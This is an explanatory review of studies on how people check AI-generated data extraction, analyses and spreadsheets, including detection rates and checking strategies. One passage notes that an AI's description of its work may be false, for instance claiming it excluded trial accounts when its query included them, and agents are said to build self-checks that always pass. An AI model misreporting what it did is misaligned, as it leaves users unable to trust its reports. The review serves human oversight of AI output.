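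Some of the "errors" were also matters of opinion, and Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that classifying errors required subjective judgment. The two methods gave matching results for 77.2% of items and differed on the other 22.8%. Their error rates add up to only 20%, so the judges must have accepted two different answers as correct for at least 2.8% of items.

Missing data was the most common error with both methods. A study of patient records, *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, gives a likely reason why AI can help. A person searching many notes under time pressure may stop at the first plausible value or overlook a mention, and an AI can point out the value they missed. The person still has to search the source for anything the AI also missed.

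These are error rates for the finished data, so they don't show how many of Claude's own errors the reviewers caught. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a basis for a rough estimate. On 107 trials of complementary medicine, two language models were at least 95% accurate alone and at least 97% accurate with human help. If the true values were exactly 95% and 97%, the human check removed a net two of every five errors. Assisted extraction took 14.7 minutes, compared with 86.9 by conventional methods.

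People can improve the results more when the AI is less accurate. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, annotators checked a sample of output from a specialized model called LEADS and found that it got only 66% of study characteristics and 57% of trial results right. Two medical researchers who used its output as a reference reached 85% accuracy across four kinds of data, compared with 80% without it, and worked 27% faster. They said the output helped them find the right place in a paper even when it was wrong. With only two participants, this is closer to a demonstration than a test. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* also had two participants, who each extracted data from five studies by hand and checked the AI's work on five others.

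There is little other research. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, by Mishra, Vats and Wang, found only seven eligible studies in a May 2026 search of work published since the start of 2025. Gartlehner and colleagues used Claude versions 2.1 to 3.5, all now more than two years old. Newer models probably make fewer errors, so reviewers have less to fix but also less reason to stay alert.

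Double extraction, in which two people extract the same data independently and then settle their differences, is a tougher comparison. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that compares this method with one person checking an AI. The trial uses numbers of patients and medical events from ten clinical trials. In double extraction, two people who arrive at different numbers know which value to look up again, while a person who accepts the AI's wrong number has no such warning.

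## How do people check results the AI has calculated?

To check a number the AI has calculated, a person has to judge whether the AI answered the right question, used the right rows and did the right arithmetic. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 people do this with access to the AI's explanation, its code and all the data.

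### An intern's question and the AI's answer

The participants all had data analysis experience and worked at a large software company, in jobs from software engineer to finance manager. They had to imagine that an intern had given a dataset and a question to an AI assistant, and that the intern didn't know whether the answer was right. They had about 40 minutes to judge up to four such answers, thinking aloud as they worked.

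The answers came from Code Interpreter, a 2023 feature of ChatGPT that wrote and ran code. Gu and colleagues started with 660 questions that data scientists had written about public datasets, and looked for ones that the AI got wrong. They used eight flawed analyses and two correct ones, and left the AI's code and explanations unchanged. Four of the flawed analyses were:

| The intern's question | What the AI did |
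|---|---|
| How many items bought in November did buyers return? | It counted units instead of different products |
| What are the five top-rated Nivea products? | It missed the products listed under "Nivea Men" |
| Which hotels rank worse than in 2021? | It took a column that only flagged the year 2021 for the 2021 ranking |
| What is the cheapest time of day to fly to Chennai? | It compared the lowest single fares instead of the average fares |

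Participants couldn't ask the AI anything, but they could read its explanation and open the code behind each step on the left of the screen. The right side showed the original data, the final result and the tables in between, which participants could sort and filter, with small charts summarizing each column.

They did have a fuller description of the goal than the AI had received. This matters because "items" can mean units or products, and the intended meaning isn't clear from the intern's short question. In another case, the AI had to calculate the percentage of shows in each language within each genre. The researchers marked its answer wrong because the percentages added up to 100 for each genre rather than for each language, but the answer matched the literal wording of the intern's question.

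The same ambiguity can easily arise in the drinks company's table. Coffee's 120 for January to March is 49% of all sales in that quarter, but 44% of coffee's sales for the half-year. Each set of percentages adds up to 100 in one direction, so a checker who looks for a total of 100 also has to know whether to add down or across.

### Reading the steps or looking at the numbers

Gu and colleagues distinguish two ways of checking. In procedure-oriented checking, people look at what the AI did, for example by reading the growth column's formula and seeing that it divides by the later quarter. In data-oriented checking, they look at whether the data make sense, for example by recalculating coffee's growth by hand or wondering how iced tea could have grown by 100% from nothing.

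People began 41 of their 52 checks with the AI's procedure. In 48 stretches, they followed its steps and used the data tables as support, compared with nine in which they used only the explanation or code. People used data-oriented checking in 25 of the 52 checks.

The paper's main finding about timing is that analysts turned to the data once they noticed a possible problem. Its appendix lists the sequence of every check, and the sequences support a weaker version of this. On seven of the 38 occasions when someone noticed a problem, they went straight to a verdict. On the other 31 they kept checking:

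| Before noticing a problem | Then turned or kept to the data | Then turned or kept to the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the procedure | 13 | 12 |
| Checking the data | 4 | 2 |

People who had been following the procedure were about as likely to stay with it as to switch. But data-oriented checking became much more common after people became suspicious, rising from six to 17 of these 31 occasions.

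Switching from reading the code to checking the data makes sense when someone needs to know whether a suspicious step affected the answer. One software engineer noticed that the AI had left out "Nivea Men". They filtered the original table by brand and looked up individual products to see whether the omission mattered, which they couldn't have learned by reading the code more closely.

### Five people check a wrong flight count

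One question was which city had the most incoming flights, and how many flights each airline had to that city with one week left until departure. The AI filtered the data in the wrong order, which matters because the busiest city overall may not be the busiest among flights a week away. It also counted rows of the booking data instead of flights, although one flight could fill several rows.

Suppose Delhi has two flights that take up four rows in total, and Mumbai has three flights with one row each. The second mistake, counting rows instead of flights, makes Delhi look busier by four to three, although Mumbai has more flights.

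Five participants checked this analysis. A data analyst with ten years' experience saw from the explanation that the steps were in the wrong order. They then read the code with the data tables open beside it, suspected that the AI hadn't grouped the rows by flight code, and confirmed this in the result table. A software engineer also spotted the wrong order in the explanation.

A technology strategist who had never used Python, the language of the AI's code, investigated the procedure because 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot". A fourth participant also noticed a problem while following the steps.

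The fifth, a software engineer with 15 years' experience, accepted the answer. They doubted the result table at first because it showed too little information. Then they compared the explanation and code with the data, and decided that the result "looked more or less correct". This comparison could only show that the AI had carried out its own plan. The error was in the plan itself, and to see it, the engineer had to compare the plan with the question. The same engineer did find the error in the Chennai fares.

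### An expectation taken from the AI

A program manager who used spreadsheets every day accepted the AI's incorrect count of returned items after a seemingly careful check. They went through the original data, worked out what the answer should be, and found that it matched the AI's result. But they had used the AI's explanation and code to work out their answer, so it contained the same mistake. In the paper's illustration of this task, the AI answers 5, but there were only two different products.

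Two other participants avoided this when they checked the Chennai fares. One, a data analyst, broke the question into steps without the AI's help and realized that the AI had never calculated an average. The other, whom Gu and colleagues describe in an earlier version of the paper, redid the calculation in the data tables and got a different result. It therefore helps to decide what the answer should look like before reading how the AI got there.

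The AI can also make checking easier by stating its assumptions. In the hotel analysis, it wrote that it was "assuming" the 2021 column contained that year's rank, and two participants saw that this was wrong. Gu and colleagues say people often noticed errors faster when the AI had spelled out how it read the data, though the study didn't deliberately vary whether the AI did this.

### How background shaped the checking

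People tended to start with the kind of work they knew. One software engineer wanted to go straight to the code, and another compared the task to a code review. The program manager who accepted the returns figure had worked with hundreds of thousands of rows of data and focused on the data in both of their tasks. Five participants who began by planning the check said they were used to setting expectations and looking for problems in data.

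Some people checked the AI's results without knowing much Python. The strategist worked out how they would answer a question about film actors in SQL, a database language, and compared those steps with the AI's explanation and code comments. Others relied on their knowledge of filters, sorting and totals.

Difficulty with the code lowered six participants' confidence. Three of the six had described themselves as very comfortable with programming, so self-described comfort is a poor guide to whether someone can follow a particular script. The evidence on the effect of background comes mostly from interviews in which people described their own habits, and with 22 participants the researchers couldn't separate the effects of job, experience and personality.

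### What share of the errors did the analysts find?

Gu and colleagues wanted to describe how people check, and they don't report a detection rate, but their appendix has enough data to estimate a rough upper limit. In 28 of the 39 checks of flawed analyses, the person noticed a possible problem, and one of those 28 checks ended without a verdict. If nobody rejected an answer without first noticing a possible problem, people correctly rejected at most 27 of the 39 (69%).

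The true share may well be lower, because the problem a person noticed wasn't always the real one. People also noticed possible problems in six of the 13 checks of correct analyses. The conditions favoured detection, because the participants were experienced, had been told the goal explicitly, and had already seen an AI mistake in a practice task, and a researcher prompted them to keep talking.

### Marketers check a description

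Many people who ask an AI to analyze sales figures can't read code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested such people in two online surveys of marketing and sales professionals, one with ten participants and one with 18. The participants had a university degree and used marketing data at least once a month, but had no professional experience of programming or data science.

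Participants judged answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary television company. The answers came from Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and contained the model's own errors rather than ones the researchers had planted. The model wrote and ran code, then described its methods and results in words. Participants saw only the description, which the researchers had corrected where it didn't match the code.

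Virk and Liu did a lot to make participants suspicious of the AI. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants first had to restate the AI's method in their own words, then list its shortcomings. The three who did best in the first survey got a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

The researchers sorted the flaws by the knowledge needed to find them, and a flaw could belong to more than one group:

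| Task | Example of a flaw | Knowledge that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model to predict sales | The description gives the model's error as a number that is hard to interpret | Technical, or general critical thinking |
| Adjust the drivers of sales to maximize them | The AI "optimizes" a competitor's online advertising | Marketing |
| Find the sales gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | The AI tests only $1,000 | Technical, or general critical thinking |
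| Explain sudden peaks in sales | The AI doesn't consider holidays | Marketing |

The first of these shows how little a description can give a reader to work with. The AI preferred one model because its mean squared error was lower, at about 133,936,095. With $p_i$ as the predicted sales for week $i$, $a_i$ as the actual sales and $n$ as the number of weeks, the formula is:

$$\text{Mean squared error} = \frac{(p_1-a_1)^2 + (p_2-a_2)^2 + \dots + (p_n-a_n)^2}{n}$$

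The square root, about 11,573, is a typical error in the same units as the sales. Whether that is good depends on the size of weekly sales, which the description doesn't give. The AI had also set aside only 20% of the data for the test, so if each row covers one week, it chose between the models based on five or six weeks. A marketing associate who read this description saw no "obvious deficiencies".

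### What they found and what they missed

In the first survey, participants flagged real flaws of every kind, but no kind consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad decision. Half noticed that the AI had tested only one price. Most overlooked the effect of holidays, although seasonal sales are basic marketing knowledge.

| Knowledge that could reveal the flaw | Share of the flaws that participants found | Among the eight flaws the paper gives as examples |
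|---|---|---|
| Technical | 72.2% | 6 |
| Marketing | 33.3% | 5 |
| Neither | 40.7% | 2 |

The percentages are shares of the flaws people found, not detection rates. Of those flaws, 72.2% were technical, perhaps because most of the flaws present were technical. Marketing flaws seem to make up a smaller share of the flaws marketers found than of the paper's examples. Eight examples are too few to establish this, but it is consistent with the missed holidays.

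Virk and Liu describe the percentages as shares of 79 flaws, but no whole number of flaws out of 79 gives 33.3% or 40.7%. All three percentages fit a total of 54, which may be the number of flaws left after removing repeats.

Participants noticed faulty steps more often than missing ones. For example, nobody named the extra variables the AI should have added to help predict sales.

Virk and Liu give several other reasons for the failures. Some people commented on the approach in general terms without examining the steps. Some misunderstood the technical content, like the participant who thought the test should use more data than the training. Others were satisfied with the answer. Several wanted charts or concrete figures, and a chief marketing officer fairly objected that "we're just supposed to trust the results", since the study gave participants nothing else to judge them by.

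### Clearer steps and alternative methods

For the second survey, Virk and Liu split the descriptions into numbered steps. Each of the 18 participants judged four answers in this form and four that also listed two alternative methods for each step. When the answer showed only the steps, eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price. When it also listed alternatives, four of nine noticed, compared with five of ten in the first survey.

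These differences are weak evidence that the layout mattered. If it had no effect, a gap as large as eight of nine versus five of ten would still arise about one time in seven. This was also the only flaw for which the steps clearly helped. The second survey used newly generated answers, so the layout wasn't the only thing that changed.

With the alternatives, people found more flaws on tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7 but fewer on tasks 2, 4 and 8. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives encouraged critical thinking on some tasks but were too technical on others.

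A simpler explanation is that one group of participants was better at the tasks. The researchers alternated the two versions for each participant. If they did so in task order, the same nine people had alternatives on the odd-numbered tasks and none on the even-numbered ones. Those nine would then have done better on all seven tasks, whatever effect the alternatives had. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't list which version each participant saw on each task. But Virk and Liu do report large differences between individuals that neither experience nor time spent explained.

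### Can business professionals check an AI's analysis?

Virk and Liu conclude that business professionals "cannot reliably verify" AI-generated data analyses on their own. Their survey of ten people supports part of this conclusion. Five of them noticed the single test price, and if each had a 90% chance of noticing it, a result that poor would occur in about one in 600 surveys. But the sample is too small to show how unreliable such checking is, because the result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

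Deciding what the participants should have found is also difficult. The questions were open, like "Why are there sudden peaks in sales on certain dates?", and the list of flaws included whatever valid points the researchers or participants raised, so nobody could be expected to think of them all.

One of the flaws participants missed may not be a flaw. When the AI looked for ways to maximize sales, it kept each driver of sales within its past range, and no participant objected. Virk and Liu say it should have considered, for instance, spending more on advertising than ever before. But the task instructions called for "reasonable ranges" and required the AI to use the random forest model from the previous task. A random forest predicts by averaging past outcomes, so it can't forecast the effect of unprecedented spending.

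| | Gu and colleagues | Virk and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 people with data analysis experience | 10 and 18 marketing and sales professionals |
| What they could inspect | Explanation, code, charts and data | A written description of methods and results |
| What they had to do | Decide whether an answer was right, and why | List the shortcomings of an answer |
| AI | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | Llama-3.1-70B |
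| Errors found | At most 69%, by the estimate above | No overall rate; 5 of 10 people for one flaw |

The studies differ in too many ways to show how much expertise or access to code helps. But experienced analysts with full access also accepted wrong answers, so expertise isn't sufficient.

The most important difference is probably that Gu and colleagues' participants had the data and the survey participants didn't. Most of the ways the first group confirmed an error, such as filtering the original table or redoing a sum, were impossible in the surveys. An actual marketing manager would have the spreadsheet, know the company, and be able to ask a colleague or question the AI. The surveys support a narrower conclusion, that people without technical training can't be relied on to find the flaws in an analysis by reading the AI's description of it.

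Outside a study, such a description may also be false. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes how an AI might report that it excluded trial accounts when its query included them. Similarly, in one of Gu and colleagues' analyses, the AI mentioned that some films had unusable budget figures but left them in the calculation. Virk and Liu's participants didn't face this problem because the researchers had corrected the descriptions.

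### Checking at work

Participants in both studies were there to look for mistakes. Researchers have a harder time observing what people do on their own, and most of the evidence is self-reported. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a May 2025 survey, about three quarters of the Americans who answered a question about checking AI output said they checked it at least sometimes. Some said they compared the output with other websites, but no website can confirm growth figures calculated from a company's own sales.

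In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analyzed 527 researchers' accounts of a recent task for which they had used AI to help with code. Handling data was one of the most common tasks. More than half (52.8%) said they checked the code by running it. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person.

Running code shows whether it crashes, but every flawed analysis in Gu and colleagues' study ran without crashing. Some of the researchers also inspected the output, which can reveal other errors. O'Brien and colleagues note that the evidence on checking data by eye is mixed. It worked for some of the analysts in Gu and colleagues' study, but another study found that it made people overconfident in wrong results.

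The researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the methods they reported. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the AI and themselves. A colleague's statement that they have checked an AI's figures is therefore weak evidence of careful checking unless they also say how they did it.

### Do newer models leave different errors?

The models of late 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B and make fewer mistakes on the same work. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested several AI systems on KramaBench, a set of 104 data analysis tasks that require finding the right files as well as analyzing them. The best system scored 0.46 with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and 0.74 with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Human experts scored 0.77.

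The remaining errors can be hard to see. Yan and colleagues examined 1,054 attempts by DS-STAR, an AI agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent checks its own plans and results as it works, but 580 attempts scored zero. In 405 of those, it delivered a wrong result that looked normal and gave no sign of failure. In one, it was supposed to put two top-five rankings side by side, but it paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows.

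A table with 25 rows where there should be five is at least suspicious. The most common kind of error was a wrong scope or selection, such as using the wrong source or the wrong part of the data. Yan and colleagues then built a system that compares an agent's steps with the data and rejects or questions doubtful ones. It made far fewer errors in reshaping and combining data than DS-STAR, but almost as many in scope or selection:

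| Share of delivered results with this error | DS-STAR | With automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong transformation of the data | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |

The errors Yan and colleagues report suggest which kinds will be left for people to catch as software catches more of the mechanical ones. A program can reject a merge that doesn't specify which rows belong together, but it can't determine from the data whether a manager who asks about returned items means units or products. Yan and colleagues don't break down the errors by model, so their results aren't direct evidence that newer models make different kinds of mistakes from older ones.

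## How can anyone tell that a whole AI-built workbook is right?

No single check can show that a workbook is right, because its model may not fit the problem or its formulas may not carry out the model. A model here means the rules that turn inputs into results, such as "profit is revenue minus cost". *Accuracy in Spreadsheet Modelling Systems* (Grossman, 2008) also treats inputs as a separate source of error. In Grossman and Hsu's largest case, the data value that Claude changed was an input error in a workbook whose model and formulas were otherwise right.

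### Sound formulas in the wrong model

In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) asked 72 business students to build a spreadsheet for a bid on a wall. The wall is 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick. A crew of two works three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each, plus 20% for benefits. Brick costs $2 per cubic foot and lava rock costs $3. The bid adds a 30% profit margin to the expected cost.

This became known as the Wall Task. The students made 30 errors in total, and 11 of them were the same one, overlooking that the crew has two people. For the brick wall, that error has this effect:

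| Line | Correct | One worker |
|---|---|---|
| Labor hours | 3 × 8 × 2 = 48 | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| Labor cost with benefits | $576 | $288 |
| Bricks | $480 | $480 |
| Total cost | $1,056 | $768 |
| Bid | $1,372.80 | $998.40 |

Every formula in the right-hand column can be sound. Multiplying days by hours per day gives a number of hours, and the rest follows from it. Someone reading only the formulas would find nothing wrong, yet the contractor would bid $57.60 less than the job costs. The checker has to go back to the description of the job to find the error.

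A workbook might instead include both workers but calculate the lava rock bid from the cost of the brick wall. Anyone who reads that formula carefully can spot the mistake, even if they know nothing about building walls.

It isn't always clear which model is right. The instruction to add the margin to the cost suggests a brick bid of $1,372.80. But accountants often define a profit margin as a share of the price, which would make the bid $1,056 divided by 0.7, or $1,508.57. A contractor who wanted to keep 30% of the price would keep only 23% with the lower bid, and only the contractor can say which definition they meant.

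### Small problems and uneven results

Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026), in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, tested five custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers have adapted for a particular use. The paper came out in April 2026, but the main experiments used GPT-4o and one of the workbooks contains dates from June 2025, so the results describe an older generation of AI.

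The researchers wanted spreadsheets that people could reuse with new inputs, and set five requirements: each input has its own cell, formulas do all the calculations, no formula contains a typed-in number, cells have suitable labels, and the calculations are accurate. If a bid formula contains 1.3 instead of a reference to the margin cell, it gives the right answer today but won't update when somebody changes the margin.

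They first tried all five tools on 16 short prompts:

| Tool | Errors the researchers noted |
|---|---|
| Excel AI | Few, usually in the input section |
| Document Maker | Fewest, but complex formulas |
| GPT Excel | Few, but formulas sometimes missing |
| Spreadsheet Maker | Unfinished formulas and wrong cell references |
| Doc Maker | Many, including two models that gave zero |

According to the paper's text, Excel AI, not Document Maker, had the fewest technical errors. The researchers had ChatGPT write these summaries from their notes. One table covers three tools and another covers two, so "fewest" may only mean the fewest of three.

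They chose Excel AI for eight more problems, such as finding the area of a room or the cost of buying apples every day. Seven of the eight workbooks met all five requirements. The exception was the workbook for the apple problem, which gave no prices or quantities, so the tool made some up for each day of June. It typed in each day's cost as a number, then added a column of formulas that multiplied this cost by the number of apples again.

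Grossman and colleagues call this workbook accurate in a narrow sense because its prices, quantities and daily costs are right. But the "Total Spending" cell wrongly shows about $1,352, while the daily costs add up to $160.09. A rough check would have exposed the error. The highest price was $1.18 and the largest purchase was 13 apples, so 30 days could not have cost more than about $460.

In two attempts at the Wall Task, Excel AI produced the right numbers without any formulas and offered to make the spreadsheet "dynamic". The first time, the resulting model met every requirement. The second time, Excel had to repair the file before opening it, and some formulas were wrong or missing. The first prompt had included three short instructions about the output and the second had none, but the researchers couldn't explain why the results differed.

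The researchers describe a "problem of confidence", which is how anyone can trust a spreadsheet that somebody or something else has built. A person with little training can check the first four requirements by displaying the formulas. Accuracy is much harder to check, because people usually build a model for a problem nobody has modeled before, so they have no known answer to compare it with. The researchers could check accuracy in a minute or two only because the problems were small and they already had correct spreadsheets.

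### Claude and the five known answers

Grossman and Hsu had the same advantage when they tested Claude for Excel on five problems in spring 2026, because they had a trusted model for each one. Students had worked on some of these models for years. The problems included the Wall Task and ranged from an exercise with nine data values to a power company teaching case with 101. Grossman and Hsu compared the trusted models' results with Claude's, both for the original inputs and after changing some of them, and looked briefly through Claude's formulas.

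Grossman had taken half a day to model the power company case, and Claude produced its workbook in minutes. The prompts were as simple as a request for a complete business analysis in Excel with formulas. The spreadsheet models from Sonnet and Opus were all correct, but Haiku, the smallest Claude model, sometimes made glaring errors. Haiku disappeared from the product during the study.

Claude may have seen some of the problems before, since the Wall Task is widely used in teaching. But it also did well on a problem that the researchers had never given to students and believe no AI had seen. The bigger limitation is that the test used only five teaching problems, which were fairly small.

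These workbooks are harder to correct because they repeat the same logic in more than one place. Claude couldn't use Excel's own tool for making a table that shows how a result changes with its inputs, so it put the whole model into a single cell and copied that cell down the sheet. If it did this with the faulty wall model and somebody then added the second worker to the main calculation, the bid would rise to $1,372.80, but the table would still show bids for one worker. A person who corrects a workbook like this has to look for the other copies too.

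### Harder workbooks

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, gave 20 AI agents 101 financial modeling tasks. The researchers estimated that the hardest would take an experienced person 33 hours. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, passed 16% of the tasks. A pass also required meeting nearly all of more than 100 standards for qualities such as layout and readable formulas, so a workbook could fail even if its numbers were right. On numbers alone, the best result was 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder, and 45% of the hardest group.

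The researchers also looked for the cause of each wrong result:

| Main cause | Agents using Claude or GPT models | Agents using other models |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the instructions or lacked professional judgment | 85% | 52% |
| Made an error in building or delivering the workbook | 13% | 47% |

A workbook can be wrong even when every formula does what the agent intended. One agent's workbook paid employees their full monthly salary twice a month. Another's repaid debt only from cash, although the company had an unused credit line. The Claude and GPT agents made far fewer building errors than the others, but Poeltl and colleagues say they did not make fewer errors of reading or judgment. As AI gets better at writing formulas, people checking its workbooks should probably spend more of their time on whether the workbook fits the problem.

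### Checks that work without a known answer

The simplest check for a missing part is to count the workbook's inputs and compare the total with the count of numbers in the request. The Wall Task contains 11 numbers, so its workbook should have 11 inputs, but the workbook that omits the second worker has only 10. This check won't reveal a cost that the request left out.

A test case is a set of inputs whose correct result the checker has worked out by hand. Suppose three people work for two hours on a brick wall of 10 cubic feet. Labor costs $72 with benefits and the bricks cost $20. The bid should be $119.60, but the faulty workbook gives $57.20.

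Setting every input to 1 makes the arithmetic easy but can hide an error. With a crew of one, for example, the faulty workbook gives the right bid. The checker also has to calculate the expected result from the description of the job, or they may repeat the workbook's mistake, as the program manager did in the study by Gu and colleagues.

One way to test a spreadsheet is to compare its output with a known correct result. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, considers the lack of such a result the most serious obstacle to this method, which software engineers call the oracle problem. A person can work out a bid for one wall by hand, but not ten years of a company's daily accounts. They can still calculate one month or one product, which tests that part of the workbook but not whether the parts work together correctly.

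A single matching result is also weak evidence. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbook in which an agent had to add up figures over four quarters. The formula covered the wrong quarters, but the figures were so similar that the answer came out as expected. An AI judge noticed the error by reading the formulas. Comparing the answers would not have revealed it, but changing one quarter's figure to something very different probably would have.

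Extreme inputs are useful because the checker often doesn't need to know the exact result. A wall with no thickness should need no bricks, and doubling the crew should double the cost of labor. In one workbook that Poeltl and colleagues examined, the share of customers using a product grew past 100%, which made the estimated market about 50 times too large. Another agent's workbook broke when key inputs changed substantially, even though that agent was the only one to answer all 130 questions about a ten-year company model correctly.

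Panko warns that trying a few typical and extreme values isn't enough. People tend to choose inputs that confirm their work is right, and professional software testers need weeks of training to do better. Some errors also appear only with certain combinations of inputs. Testing every combination of three values for each of the Wall Task's 11 inputs would take $3^{11}$, or 177,147, tests.

The checks an agent builds into its own workbook may not help much. One agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast was between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. Another workbook had a cell that was supposed to show "OK" only if no check had failed. It counted cells containing the word "FAIL" but ignored error messages, so it showed "OK" even when a check was broken. Poeltl and colleagues found similar faults in dozens of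 workbooks. Before trusting such a cell, a person can enter an obviously wrong number elsewhere in the workbook and see whether the cell changes.

The most thorough option is to rebuild the model without looking at the AI's version and compare the results. Grossman describes a British company, Operis, that does this for clients' spreadsheets. This comparison can't reveal an error that both versions contain, or one that doesn't affect the results for the data used.

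The Wall Task gives a rough estimate of how often two matching results are right. Of the 72 students, 45 (62.5%) built a correct model. If two students worked independently, both would be right about 39% of the time (0.625 × 0.625). They would make the same error about 3% of the time, mostly by forgetting the second worker. So when two results agree, they are right in about 39 of every 42 cases, or 93%.

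That calculation assumes that the builders' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful if the second builder is another AI. In the ten-year company model, seven agents misread the same question and reported the balance of the company's share capital, $933.6 million, instead of the change in cash, $26.4 million. Rebuilding is also slow. In the power company case, it would have taken half a day, most of the time that Claude had saved.

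### How many errors do people find by reading formulas?

The remaining method is to read every formula, which programmers call code inspection. Panko recommends it over testing with sample inputs because it takes less training and doesn't require knowing the correct result in advance. Glancing over a spreadsheet to see if it looks reasonable is common, but he found no evidence that this removes many errors, or even the most serious ones.

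In Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three.

| | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| One person | 63% |
| Group of three | 83% |

If each person had a 63% chance of finding each error, and their misses were unrelated, a group of three would find $1 - 0.37^3$, or 95%, of the errors. The real groups did worse because some errors are hard for everybody to find. Extra people also help most with these errors. Having three people check instead of one raises the chance of finding an error from 20% to 49% if it is hard to find, but only from 90% to 99.9% if it is easy.

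No group found an error that none of its members had already found alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found. Their 83% is close to the 81% that *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* calculated without any meetings. Reviewers may therefore not need to meet, as long as somebody merges their lists.

These are the best available figures for human checking before AI, but they are probably too high for real workbooks. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), the test spreadsheet had only about 20 different formulas, and the students took about 45 minutes to inspect them. At that speed, a workbook with 400 different formulas would take 15 hours. The students also missed more errors in longer formulas, and Poeltl and colleagues found that agents often write long, nested formulas on harder tasks. Panko reports that data from commercial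 software inspections suggest one person would catch only 20% to 40% of errors.

Experience with spreadsheets may not help much. In a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues, which Panko cites, people found 56% of the errors on average. Accountants did slightly better than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones.

People do even worse with their own work. In the 1996 experiment, only three of the 19 students who tried to correct their own faulty wall models succeeded. Someone checking an AI's workbook at least didn't write the formulas. But if they wrote the request, a gap in their own understanding may have caused the error, and the same gap may keep them from seeing it.

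A workbook is right only if no error that matters is left, and finding every such error is much harder than finding most of them. If a workbook contains three errors and a reviewer has a 63% chance of finding each, that reviewer will find all three 25% of the time ($0.63^3$). A group of three reviewers will do so 57% of the time.

Errors also accumulate along a chain of calculations. If a share $c$ of cells is wrong and a result depends on $N$ cells, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is:

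$$P = 1 - (1-c)^N$$

Panko's formula uses the error rate per cell and the number of cells to estimate the chance that a spreadsheet contains at least one error. In the Wall Task, 1.7% of the cells were wrong and the reference solution had 25 cells. The formula gives 35%, close to the 38% of students' spreadsheets that actually contained an error. At an error rate of 1%, it gives 10% to 18% for ten to twenty cells, though Panko writes that a mistake is almost certain by then. Reaching 95% at that rate takes about 300 cells. Many real workbooks are larger than that, so even an AI that rarely gets a cell wrong can produce a wrong final figure.

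### What got through in practice

Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 spreadsheet failures that became public between 1995 and 2026.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula or logic | 35 | A JPMorgan risk model divided by a sum instead of an average |
| Data entry | 19 | A wrong date cost Norway's sovereign wealth fund about $92 million |
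| Moving or sorting data | 17 | A shifted row sent a California county about $80 million too much |
| Hidden or embedded data | 12 | Hidden rows exposed about 18,700 Afghans who had applied to Britain for help |
| Everything else | 38 | Excel turned the names of genes into dates |

Most of the errors behind the 71 cases in the first three rows were simple. For example, dividing by the sum of two numbers instead of their average halves the result, which a test with two easy numbers would show. Thorne and Collins say that many of these organizations lacked basic checks, such as counting the rows, looking at signs and dates, and comparing totals with an independent record. In one case, the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com mistakenly sent a customer A$10.5 million and didn't notice for seven months because nobody compared the payment with the intended refund.

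Some failures came from a mismatch between the spreadsheet and what it described. In 2026, the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, was about 37 metres too short because the starting barrier positions in a spreadsheet didn't match the real starting point. Experienced staff had known to correct for this, but they had left, and their successors could not have discovered the problem by reading the formulas.

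The collection can't show how often review fails, because it leaves out errors that somebody caught in time, and news reports often omit whether anyone reviewed the spreadsheet. The JPMorgan model is a clearer case, because the bank had approved it, though under pressure. The hidden rows show that a workbook can do serious harm even if every number in it is right. Eight of the 12 cases of hidden or embedded data date from 2020 or later.

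Thorne and Collins don't attribute any of the 121 failures to AI. Seventy-nine of them date from before 2020, when AI systems that build workbooks didn't exist. Public reports of the latest cases may not mention AI. Thorne and Collins treat AI as a coming risk and expect it to change the pattern of errors. It may make fewer typing mistakes than people do, but if it generates a wrong formula, the error can recur wherever someone reuses the formula.

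## Do tools that show the AI's steps help people find errors?

Tools that show an AI's steps often make checking faster or more comfortable, but there is little evidence so far that they help people find more errors. In *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) call them co-audit tools, a term for any software that helps a person check AI output. These tools may use AI themselves, but the person still does the checking.

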